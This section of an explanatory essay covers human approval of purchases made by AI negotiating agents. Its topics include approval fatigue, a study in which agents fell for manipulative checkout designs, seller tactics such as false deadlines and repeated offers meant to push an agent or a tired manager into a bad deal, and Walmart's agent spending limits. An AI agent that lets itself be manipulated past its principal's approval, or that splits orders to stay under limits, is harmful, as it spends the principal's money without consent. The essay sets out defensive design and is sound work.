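
An "always allow" button is a worse remedy because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes, it reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent can do. Software that learns from past approvals has the same drawback. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. A program trained on 200 hurried clicks would treat almost everything as acceptable to the manager.

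There is less evidence from shopping. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on website tasks that included online checkouts. The pages used 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as preselected options and information that appears only late in the process. People also supervised the best-performing agent and could stop or override it. With this supervision, the teams avoided more of the tricks but still fell for some. The supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. Watching an agent click through a website is harder than reading one order, so the chair manager might do better. None of these studies tested managers who approve deals that an agent has negotiated.

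### Pressure on the approval step

A seller who can't get past the manager's approval can try to rush it. Alder might write that the M4 price expires in ten minutes, hoping that the agent will skip the question or the manager will skip the reading. Code prevents the first. For the second, the screen should show only the expiry time in the signed offer, and the firm can insist on enough time from the start:

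```
accept an offer for review only if
       offer.valid_until  ≥  now + 2 working days
```

Some sellers will refuse, and some short deadlines are real. The people in *Preference Is Not Permission* became more cautious when an item was scarce and information about it was weak. The firm can likewise treat an urgent offer with a missing field as one to ask about.

If nobody answers, the agent should not buy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends that the agent pause by default. Under the opposite default, Alder could send its offer at 5:55 p.m. on a Friday and have a binding order by Monday. A firm can shorten the wait by naming a deputy who receives the question after, say, four hours. Meanwhile, the agent can keep negotiating with the other suppliers.

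A veto window, in which the purchase goes ahead unless the principal objects in time, makes silence count as consent. That may suit a $60 lamp that the firm can return, since the agent could have bought it without approval, but it doesn't suit an $11,800 order that needs approval because something about it is unusual.

Code should run all the checks again when a late approval arrives, because the budget may have changed. For example, another agent may spend part of the budget on Wednesday, before the manager approves the M4 order on Thursday. The code should then refuse the order if it no longer fits the remaining budget.

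A seller can exploit fatigue more directly by sending repeated requests. Suppose the manager has an independent 5% chance of approving each bad offer. If Alder sends 20 slightly different versions of a bad offer, the chance that the manager approves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it would be higher if the manager were tired. Code can collect the offers and put only the best one to the manager at a set time. After a rejection, it can refuse further offers from that seller unless the price has fallen by at least $5 a chair or a listed term has improved.

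Under AP2, a merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request, perhaps because the user named no exact product, can force the user to return and confirm. This can prevent an honest mistake, but a dishonest merchant could use it to reach the manager whenever the agent refuses to concede. The firm should therefore count these requests towards the same limit and show them on the same screen.

### Company approval matrices and consumer products

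Companies have long decided in advance who may approve which purchases. An approval matrix lists types of purchase and amounts, and names the person who must sign. For furniture, it might look like this:

| Order total | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 | The employee who places the order |
| $5,000 to $25,000 | Purchasing manager |
| Above $25,000 | Purchasing manager and finance director |
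| Any amount, new supplier | Purchasing manager, after a supplier check |

The matrix is easy to translate into code, and the firm should keep several of its practices. The person who requests an order above the first limit can't approve it, so when an agent makes the requests, no model may hold the manager's key. A named deputy signs when the manager is away, and the software records who signed.

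Approval limits based only on amount suit a negotiating agent poorly. This matrix would send every chair order to the manager, including 40 K1s at the best available price, but let a badly overpriced $4,900 order through without review. It relies on employees who know what chairs cost and would have to explain a foolish purchase. For an agent, the firm can add the tests on price differences and contract wording, then let the agent spend more without approval when an order passes all of them.

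Consumer products offer simpler choices. On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which will give each AI agent its own profile inside a customer's account. Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) reports that customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy within a limit they set. Walmart's example limits are $50, $100 and $200. The launch was due within a month, and Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (2026) still described it as forthcoming in early November. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that makes online purchases with the user's approval, also on 21 October.

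Asking the user to approve every purchase matches what most consumers currently want. *Preference Is Not Permission* cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. But a household that has to approve every routine purchase will soon approve requests without reading them.

Walmart's spending limit avoids that, but as Rijo points out, it could apply to each order, each day or each month, and the company hasn't said which. If a customer sets a $100 limit and it applies to each order, an agent could place ten $90 orders in an afternoon and spend $900 without asking. Customers need to know what period the limit covers before they choose a figure.
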